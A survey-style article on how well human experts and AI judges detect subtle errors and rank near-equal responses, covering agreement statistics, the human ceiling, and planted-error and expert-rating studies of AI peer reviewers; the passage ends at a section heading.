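# Human experts and AI judges on subtle errors and near-equal responses

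## What is compared, and how agreement differs from accuracy

AI systems now write proofs, legal memos, medical advice, code and research reports. Domain experts check some of this work, and AI judges check a growing share of it. Domain experts are people with professional or research training in the subject, such as a mathematician reading a proof or a physician reading a treatment plan. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score, grade, compare or criticise a piece of work. AI judges are cheap and fast, so developers use them on far more material than any panel of specialists could read, and usually check a sample of their verdicts against human ones.

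Much AI oversight relies on such verdicts. A benchmark score for open-ended work is an average of them. Many training methods reward a model for whatever the judge preferred, so training can reinforce flaws that the judge misses. When a developer decides whether a new model is fit for release, much of the evidence comes from outputs that a person or another model has graded.

### Two hard tasks

A subtle error is a flaw that makes work wrong but is easy to miss on a fluent reading. For example, *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to redraw diagrams from scientific papers as editable slides. One agent redrew a diagram of a video-restoration method with the right blocks, labels and colours but pointed nearly every arrow backwards, so the slide showed the reverse of the published computation. An AI judge gave the slide 22 of 25 points for editability and 10 of 30 for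 structure. The judge had registered the problem in the structure score, but the total looked unremarkable.

The other hard task is judging near-equal pairs, where the difference in quality between two responses is small compared with the noise in judging them. When Fan and colleagues had their AI judge score the same slides three times, the scores for a single slide typically varied by about three points out of 100, so a second run could easily reverse the order of two slides scored one point apart. Researchers usually study near-equal pairs through pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better response and can sometimes declare a tie.

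These tasks are hard for different reasons. The reversed arrows are on the slide, and anyone who traces them will agree that they are reversed. In a near-equal pair, the responses may differ very little, so two competent people can disagree about which is better even if both were careful.

### Accuracy and agreement

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need an answer that does not come from the judges being tested. They can insert an error on purpose (a planted error) or use problems with a proven solution. Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors, and a judge reports eight errors, six of them real. The judge's detection rate is 60% (six of the ten errors), and its precision is 75% (six of its eight reports).

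Often there is no such answer, and researchers fall back on inter-rater agreement, which is how often two judges give the same verdict on the same item. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that machine-learning benchmarks routinely confuse agreement with accuracy. Researchers usually collect labels from several people, treat the majority vote as the truth and report a model's match with it as "accuracy". *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is unusually explicit that its "accuracy" means agreement with the benchmark's labels unless the text states otherwise. As a check, a human annotator who was not shown those labels re-judged the items that at least one of two AI judges had apparently got wrong. The new verdicts favoured one of the two judges more than the benchmark's labels had, by 1.7 points in one comparison and 3.3 in another.

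High agreement can also hide errors. In *VideoJudge* (2025), two annotators each chose the better of two responses about a video, for 250 pairs. They agreed on 94.8% of the pairs, and each matched the reference answer more than 92% of the time. In 11 pairs (4.4%), both chose the wrong response, and these count as successes when only agreement is measured. The reference came from ratings assigned when the researchers built the pairs, so some of the 11 may be faults in the reference. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes the general problem in terms of reliability and validity. Agreement shows that judges apply a scheme consistently, but the scheme itself can be biased or oversimplified.

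When an AI judge and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the item may allow more than one defensible verdict. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that comparison with human labels cannot show which of these is the case.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. If two experts mark the same 90 responses as acceptable or not, and give the same mark on 80, they agree 88.9% of the time. Some benchmarks also give half credit when only one of the judges calls a tie.

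The weakness of this measure is that some agreement happens by luck. Let an expert read 100 proofs and find a flaw in ten of them, and let an AI judge pass all 100. The two agree on 90% of the proofs, although the judge has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two judges would reach if each kept to their own mix of verdicts but handed them out at random. Here the judge always passes a proof and the expert passes 90% of them, so chance agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

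*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both percent agreement and kappa for a test of whether AI responses violate particular requirements. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.9% of items with a kappa of 0.76, which implies a chance agreement of about 54%, since (0.889 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.76. The AI judge and the humans agreed on 86.7%, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa can be much lower at almost the same percent agreement when most items get the same label. If two judges each pass 90 of 100 proofs, and agree on 84 passes and 4 flaws, they agree 88% of the time, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.33. This matters for subtle errors because flawed items are often a small minority. A low kappa on such a lopsided set may reflect the set as much as the judges, so James recommends considering the balance of labels as well as kappa.

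Following Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is commonly called "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", though not everyone accepts these cut-offs.

### Why agreement falls as two responses get closer

Assume that one of two responses really is better, that ties are not allowed, and that each of two experts independently picks the better one with probability *p*. They agree if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². So they agree

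*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

of the time. When the difference is plain and *p* is 0.95, this comes to 90.5%. When the responses are close and *p* is 0.7, it comes to 58%, barely better than two people tossing coins. Each expert still has real skill at 0.7, but most of it disappears from view in the comparison. Kappa shrinks faster still. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, chance agreement is 50% and kappa works out as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.81 in the easy case and 0.16 in the hard one.

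In real comparisons, too, agreement falls as the gap between the two responses narrows. Fan and colleagues sorted 2,990 pairwise comparisons, all with a definite human preference, by the gap between the AI judge's scores for the two slides. When the gap was at least ten points, the judge's order matched the human choice 87.0% of the time. Agreement fell to 70.2% for gaps of five to ten points, 58.2% for two to five, and 46.7% below two points, which is no better than chance. These gaps are the judge's own estimates and not quite the true differences in quality, but it is hard to see what besides true differences would produce so steady a decline. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also finds lower agreement, both among humans and between humans and AI judges, when the compared systems are close in quality.

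As a result, checking how often annotators agree with an expert is a weak form of quality control when responses are nearly equal. An annotator who guesses agrees with anybody 50% of the time. On pairs so close that even careful people are right only 60% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert 52% of the time, and it takes thousands of audited comparisons to tell 52% from 50%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this for the human preference labels that developers use in training. When most comparisons are close calls, diligent and careless annotators produce statistically similar labels.

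### The human ceiling

It seems natural to treat the level of agreement between experts as the best score an AI judge can reach, called the human ceiling. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) uses it in a typical way. Four people labeled 168 images, and pairs of them reached an average kappa of 0.531. The AI judge's kappa with each of the four was between 0.532 and 0.581. The paper concludes that the judge "is not the weak link" and that a fifth human would not have made the measurement more reliable.

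The word "ceiling" is misleading because an AI judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In the hard case, experts are right 70% of the time. If the judge is right 90% of the time, it and an expert are both right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so they agree 66% of the time, compared with 58% for two experts. The table extends the calculation, keeping the judge's accuracy at 90%.

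| Each expert is right | Two experts agree | Their kappa | Expert and 90% judge agree | Their kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 58% | 0.16 |

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found much the same thing by simulation. They created two noisy annotators, trained a simple model on the labels of both, and compared all three on new items. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model always gave the more probable label, whereas each annotator sometimes made mistakes. If the annotators also differed in strictness, the model settled between them and so agreed with each more than they agreed with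 one another. The model's agreement with the annotators could fall below their agreement with each other when it lacked information they were using. Richie and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey that found 20 real systems scoring above inter-annotator agreement.

So an AI judge can pass the ceiling by being better than the experts, but a worse judge can also pass it by sharing their mistakes. The calculation assumed that mistakes are independent, and they may not be. A judge that is right on only 60 of 100 pairs but shares 20 of each expert's 30 mistakes agrees with each expert on 70 pairs, well above the 58% ceiling and the same number as a judge that never errs. A more accurate judge can also look worse than the experts. If the two experts share 20 of their 30 mistakes with each other, they agree on 80 pairs, while the independent 90% judge agrees with each of them on only 66. Reaching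 the human ceiling therefore does not show whether a judge is worse than the experts, equal to them or better.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) ranked 54 AI judges on a comparatively easy task, scoring answers against a reference answer. Human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801, and four models showed agreement clearly above that level. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and say this could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases. The slides of Fan and colleagues raise a further problem. Their AI judge matched human choices 72.4% of the time, while human annotators matched each other only 59.1% of the time, but the first figure excludes every comparison that a human called a tie, and the second rests on just 154 pairs. When ties count as a separate verdict, the judge's agreement drops to 51–53%.

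It also matters which people's agreement is used as the ceiling. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models, all now old, on 20 collections of human judgments. On tasks with graded scores, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. They tentatively suggest that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up. Human agreement can also be so low that matching it means little. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a pilot on astronomy research questions in which human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. Every model agreed with the expert at least that well, but none of the labels were reliable.

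Xu and colleagues showed that agreement can set limits on accuracy, given further assumptions. If one expert being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the accuracy of two equally accurate experts is at most the square root of their agreement rate. For 58% agreement, that limit is 76%. A judge's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with a reference, provided that where the reference is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the mistake. If the judge's lower limit exceeds the experts' upper limit, the judge is more accurate. This test is demanding even for the judge that is right 90% of the time. It agrees with a single 70%-accurate expert on only 66% of pairs, which is below the 76% needed, and with a majority vote of five such experts on 77%, which barely passes. The assumption about the reference's mistakes is also least safe when the flaw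 is subtle, because the judge may well miss the same flaws as the experts, and this can't be detected from their verdicts alone.

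## Errors planted in scientific papers

Journals usually send a manuscript to a few specialists for peer review before publishing it. Researchers can test these reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many their reviews mention. Medical editors tested human reviewers this way in the 1990s and 2000s, and several groups have recently done the same with AI systems.

### Human reviewers at a medical journal

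The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran two of these experiments on its own reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes one in which 607 reviewers were each asked to review the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so a typical reviewer missed at least two thirds of them. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. It gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so reviewers differed a great deal in how many they found.

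Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors related to the study's context.

Ten years earlier, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues got a similar result in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998). They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports helped.

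Training did not help much either. The 2008 figures come from a trial in which one group of reviewers attended a workshop, another received a self-taught package and a control group got neither. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the training, which covered what editors want from reviewers and how to appraise a randomised trial. Trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to a summary of the trial by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

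### How many errors AI reviewers find

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The first errors were so basic that the models found them easily. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required and a sentence in another paper explaining how the main outcome was calculated.

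The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59. Of the commercial tools, Refine.ink found 57 and Reviewer3 came last with 30. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper, compared with about 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Litvak cautions against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors.

Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, but combining different systems turned up many more. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93. So a model seems to miss mostly the same errors on each run, while different models miss different ones.

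Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test of twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 177 errors in the astrophysics papers and 180 in the machine learning papers, with about four in each altered copy. Their own system, Skepthical, did best in astrophysics, finding 70.6% of the errors. It combines models from three companies with computer algebra, code that checks the numbers and a step that downloads and reads cited papers. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with a long set of instructions found 81.1%, and Skepthical's 76.7% was statistically indistinguishable from that.

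Other systems did far worse. Two small models trained specifically to review papers or find errors in them found less than 3% of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when its entire prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3% with the long instructions. A detection rate for "AI reviewers" therefore means little without knowing the model and the prompt.

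The overlap between systems was low here too. Skepthical and Claude Code, a coding agent that received the same long instructions, were among the best reviewers in astrophysics, yet the correlation between the errors they found was only 0.27. For citation and numerical errors it was about 0.04, so one system finding an error barely changed the chance that the other had found it.

### Missing information

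In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details (a public record of the planned analysis) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would probably ask about the missing information.

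Omissions are probably difficult to catch because nothing on the page points to them. A reader can often check a wrong number against the rest of the paper, but noticing a missing disclosure requires knowing that it should be there. Litvak cites an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models had trouble identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

### Subtle and blatant errors

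Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors of four types at three levels of severity, which they call subtle, clear and blatant. They made three altered copies of each paper, arranged so that every combination of type and severity appeared once. The table gives examples of subtle and blatant errors, and gives detection rates averaged over all systems except the two small specialised models.

| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example | Astrophysics: subtle / blatant found | Machine learning: subtle / blatant found |
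|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A slightly altered figure from a cited paper | A cited conclusion turned into its opposite | 8.7% / 24.3% | 21.5% / 51.9% |
| Numbers | 0.34 in the body, 0.35 in the abstract | Percentages that add up to 115% | 53.6% / 72.0% | 57.0% / 71.1% |
| Mathematics | A wrong sign on a minor term | An equation with mismatched units or array shapes | 47.3% / 59.3% | 54.8% / 64.4% |
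| General | A typo | An abstract that contradicts the body | 53.5% / 69.3% | 71.1% / 80.7% |

The three strongest systems (Skepthical, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with the long instructions) found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. The weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. Severity made a big difference in some cases. For example, GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt found 42% of the subtle numerical errors in astrophysics and all of the blatant ones. But with only 15 papers per field, the overall rise in detection from subtle to blatant errors was statistically clear only for citations in astrophysics, and for citations, numbers and mathematics in machine learning.

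Some subtle errors, such as a typo or a slip in the second decimal place, don't make a paper wrong. For general errors, the middle level of subtlety is closer to what matters for oversight, since it includes methods that don't match the results and references to evidence that doesn't exist. In one astrophysics paper, the planted text justified a choice by citing "preliminary checks" that appeared nowhere else. The systems found only 41% of general errors at this level in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning, lower rates than at either extreme.

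Citation errors were the hardest type, probably because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to notice them. Skepthical always opens the cited papers for the claims it selects, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, and Zubeldia and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to judge many of the claims without opening the cited papers.

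### False alarms

A reviewer can raise its detection rate by complaining about everything, so detection rates are hard to interpret without a measure of precision. Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, or about seven comments per planted error found. With reasoning switched off, it made 704 comments and found 66, or nearly eleven per error. Nobody checked whether the other comments were correct, though many may be, since the original papers had flaws of their own.

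Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false objections by having each system review unaltered copies of the papers. AI judges, helped by computer algebra and code, then identified which objections were clearly false. In astrophysics, 2.8% of Skepthical's objections were clearly false, and in machine learning 4.0% were. Most other systems stayed below 10%, but the three single models with the long instructions ranged from 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

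The high precision that these figures suggest for the better systems is probably overstated. The count of false alarms leaves out ambiguous objections and covers only objections that a model had first picked out as definite claims of error. The judges also agreed much less when deciding whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was valid. The correlation between any two judges was between 0.32 and 0.58 on that task, compared with at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review mentioned a known planted error. One of the researchers compared the verdicts on planted errors with their own for a single paper and agreed on 127 of 132, but nobody did the same for the verdicts on general objections.

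There was also a trade-off between detection and false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short prompt that listed the types of error to look for, it found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, and 17.1% of its objections to the clean copies were false. With the long instructions, it found 61.3%, and only 3.4% of its objections were false. An editor who has to read the reviews might well prefer the long instructions, despite the lower detection rate.

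### AI reviews at a large conference

AAAI, a major AI research conference, tried AI reviewing on live submissions for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. They took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

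The system first converted each PDF into text with explicit markup, because the underlying model, GPT-5, misread equations and tables in the PDF alone. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, each with its own prompt and access to the findings of the earlier ones:

1. The story stage looked at the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supported the main claim.
2. The presentation stage looked at clarity and organisation.
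3. The evaluations stage looked at the experiments, baselines and statistics, and could run code.
4. The correctness stage looked at equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, and could also run code.
5. The significance stage searched the web for related published work.

GPT-5 combined the findings into a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

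To test the system, Biswas and colleagues had a model make 783 damaging edits to 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one edit per altered copy. The system found 63.9% of them, while GPT-5 with a single reviewing prompt found 42.9%. The system did best on correctness (76%) and evaluations (75%) and worst on significance (45%). Its specialised significance stage had found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of these.

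Two people checked a random sample of 35 edits. They agreed that 22 were real errors that a reviewer should report and that nine were too minor to mention, and they disagreed about the other four. So a sensible reviewer might ignore perhaps a third of the "errors" in this test. The 63.9% is hard to interpret because a miss could be a failure to notice a problem or a reasonable judgment that it didn't matter.

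Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, and received 5,834 responses. Each response concerned one review, so the number of people is probably smaller. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61).

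Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). This is roughly what one would expect from a reviewer that detects more errors but with lower precision. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. Among reviewers and senior members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would likely have caught.

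However, the survey measures opinions, and nobody checked whether the technical errors that respondents said the AI had found were real. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so if authors are generally harsher about reviews of their own work, this imbalance alone would lower the overall average for human reviews. The preference for AI reviews was also stronger among authors than among the reviewers and senior members.

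### Comparing people and AI across separate studies

None of these experiments gave the same altered papers to both human reviewers and AI systems. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of the major errors, while the better AI systems found 60–80% of the errors planted in other papers. Differences between the experiments could account for much of this gap.

Whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find. Litvak kept making the errors harder until the models missed many of them, so the score of 71 partly reflects where he stopped. Human psychologists might have found 20 of those errors, or 90. The *BMJ* reviewers were looking for flaws in medical trials, which may be easier or harder to find than a wrong sign in an astrophysics paper.

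The two groups also had different tasks. Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent a little under two hours on a paper, according to figures in the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. They were advising an editor, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made more than 50 comments per paper, and the scoring did not penalize bad ones. Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer, and two reviewers who each find 30% of the errors would together find about half if their misses were unrelated.

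The separate studies support some weaker conclusions. Specialists working under ordinary conditions miss most of the serious errors planted in a paper, so a review that raises no objections is weak evidence that the paper is sound. The better AI systems can find many planted errors at very little cost, but they still miss a substantial share, including some that would affect whether a reader should believe the result. To find out which kind of reviewer is better, researchers would have to give both the same altered and unaltered papers, set comparable limits on review length, count false alarms, and use graders who don't know who wrote each review.

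### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Even that experiment would not show how well the results apply to errors that scientists make on their own. A planted error is usually a local edit to a paper that was otherwise consistent. In one astrophysics paper, for example, the planted error changed a constant from 360 to 370 in one section but not elsewhere, so a reviewer could find it by comparing passages. A scientist who had the wrong value in mind would probably have used it throughout, including in the calculations, leaving no inconsistency to find. AI systems can check consistency quickly and tirelessly, so tests with planted errors of this kind may overstate how well these systems would find natural errors.

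Invalid or trivial planted errors, by contrast, lower the detection rate without showing that the reviewer missed anything important. The check by Biswas and colleagues suggests that such errors can be common. Litvak also spot-checked the 100 psychology errors rather than verifying every one by hand.

Another worry is that AI systems might be unusually good at finding errors that an AI invented. The data from Zubeldia and colleagues allow a rough check, because a Claude model wrote the astrophysics errors and a Gemini model wrote the machine-learning ones. If models were better at finding errors written by their own family, Gemini's score should have risen the most from astrophysics to machine learning. With the long instructions, it rose 14 points, while Claude's rose 19 and GPT-5.5's rose 20. This is only one comparison, and the two fields differ in other ways, but it shows no sign of such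 an advantage.

A little evidence exists on how well human reviewers catch natural flaws. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Reviewers at the *BMJ* caught more of the planted errors, about 30%. Reporting deficiencies are mostly missing information, so people may have some of the same trouble with omissions that Litvak found in AI systems.

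Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over many categories, but some kinds are surely more common in real papers than others, and nobody knows the proportions. A score of 71 may understate how useful the best system would be in practice if omissions are rare, or greatly overstate it if they are common. Litvak considers estimating the proportions from the AI reviews. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type of planted error, one could assume that real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers report. This can't work for types that no system ever finds, because zero reports multiplied by any factor is still zero.

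## Scientists' ratings of human and AI reviews of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviewers on the same real manuscripts, which the experiments with planted errors never did. They asked domain experts to rate each reviewer's criticisms. The study measures what those experts thought of the criticisms reviewers made. It can't give a detection rate, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the manuscripts.

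The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, the journal had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted the manuscript as it stood before review. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed that version. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. 45 scientists, 23 of them faculty members, spent 469 hours rating the reviews of papers in their own subfields.

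### Rating one criticism at a time

The researchers split every review into single criticisms, each about one aspect of the paper, which gave 2,960 in total. For example, one human reviewer asked for a comparison with a common simulation method, and that request counts as one criticism. The experts answered up to three questions about each:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer no if there was any slight doubt, so a "wrong" criticism may only be unclear.
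2. If it is correct, how significant is it? A criticism scores 2 if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it concerns something like a typo or style, and 0 if the review would be better without it.
3. If it scores at least 1, does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning to support it?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. Each expert also picked the best and worst human review of the paper. The table gives averages over papers. The significance figures cover only correct criticisms, and the evidence figures cover only correct criticisms that scored at least 1 for significance.

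| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human (p = 0.009), though the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

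On correctness alone, the order reversed. The top-rated human was wrong in 7.7% of criticisms, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.3% for Claude and 18.1% for Gemini. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were more often significant. Of every 100 criticisms, about 94 from top-rated humans were correct and 50 were both correct and significant, compared with 87 and 59 for GPT-5.2. Whether criticisms had enough evidence made little difference to this comparison, because almost all the significant ones did.

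### Short AI reviews and long human ones

The combined measure is a share, which favours a reviewer who makes only a few important points. The AI reviewers had instructions to list at most five criticisms, put the most significant first and leave out minor issues. They averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and contained as many as 72. Journal reviewers are also expected to mention small problems. If the human reviewers had kept only their five most important points, their share would probably have been higher.

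Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, and they average by paper to account for differences in length. Averaging prevents long reviews from dominating the result, but a human reviewer's minor remarks still lower their share of fully positive criticisms on each paper. The human reviewers did better by number, as the experts' ratings work out at about five fully positive criticisms per top-rated human review and 2.4 per GPT-5.2 review. The experts' overall judgments also favoured the human reviews more than the combined measure did. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and that the other models did so in 30–32%.

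The format may also have helped the AI reviewers' ratings for evidence. Their instructions required them to quote the paper, its code or other literature and explain each quotation, while the human reviewers had no such requirement.

The experts could also tell which reviews came from an AI, because the rating sheet labelled them "AI Reviewer 1" to "AI Reviewer 3" and their criticisms had a fixed structure that the human ones lacked. Experts who distrust AI might have marked the AI reviews down, while those who expected little might have been impressed by a competent review. The data can't show which effect was larger.

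The models may also have learned from the published papers or their reviews during training, since some of the papers date from as early as 2020, and blocking the publishers' sites can't remove that knowledge. Knowledge of later research sometimes counted against the AI reviewers, too. Claude cited a study that appeared two years after the manuscript, and the expert marked the criticism as incorrect for that reason while accepting its substance. Every manuscript in the study eventually appeared in a journal, so the results provide little evidence about papers with fatal flaws.

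### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Claude made one of the clearest mistakes in its review of a paper that projected future air pollution in China. It complained that the paper had not corrected for climate models' tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 described the correction, with an equation that adjusted the model's output to match observations. The criticism would have been reasonable if the correction had been missing, so an editor who had not read the methods closely might have believed it.

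Among 260 expert comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, 37 described this kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues attribute it to agents losing details when they summarise long material to fit their memory limits. In another case, however, Gemini reported that an MRI paper did not describe its imaging methods, apparently because the passage describing them had no subheading.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting information needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that it was missing but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this information internal and does not expect authors to release it. Claude objected that an ecology paper drew global projections from models that explained only 5–36% of the variance. The expert responded,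 "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

The experts also praised the AI reviewers for finding subtle errors, especially in statistics and code. In a paper on predicting protein interactions, GPT-5.2 found that the released code used the test data to choose the best version of the model, which can inflate the reported accuracy. The expert confirmed this and added that the code misleadingly labeled the test score as a validation score. Another expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read a paper's code at all, which the expert said would take too much time to do regularly.

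Kim and colleagues say that human reviewers do not share the AI reviewers' weaknesses, but the team sorted only comments about the AI reviews into categories, so there are no comparable counts for people. The lowest-rated human reviewers were wrong in about a fifth of their criticisms, more often than any of the models.

### Overlap between reviewers

To measure overlap, the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. A pair counted as a match if both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, then classified roughly 65,000 pairs. The researchers adjusted the totals for its error rates.

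Criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in about 21% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The paper's introduction gives 3.1% for humans, which excludes matches where both reviewers also cited the same evidence.

The human figure is uncertain. GPT-5.4 originally matched 6.0% of the human pairs, and the adjustment for false matches removed almost half of these. The adjustment may not be right for human pairs, because the test pairs included no pairs of human criticisms. Even so, the confidence interval for humans ends at 7.7%, well below the 16.2% at which the interval for AI reviewers starts.

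The difference in length also exaggerates the gap. Two reviews that share two points have two matches among 81 pairs (2.5%) if each makes nine points, but two among 16 (12.5%) if each makes four. The gap is smaller when counting criticisms instead of pairs. On the 53 papers with three complete reviews of each kind, about 76% of AI criticisms matched one from another AI, and about 55% of human criticisms matched one from another human. This count has the opposite bias, because a longer review offers more criticisms to match. The AI reviewers were more alike on both measures, which may limit how much a panel of them can catch.

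A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and another human reviewer raised about 26%. Together, the three AI reviewers pointed to the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same complaint for only 46%. Among the human criticisms that scientists rated fully positive, they raised 59%.

Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The experts marked 82% of these as correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms, but gave somewhat fewer a fully positive rating (48% compared with 55%). So the journals' reviewers had missed valid points that the AI reviewers found. The AI reviewers also missed many valid points that the human reviewers raised, but with only five criticisms each they could not have covered everything.

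### How much the experts disagreed

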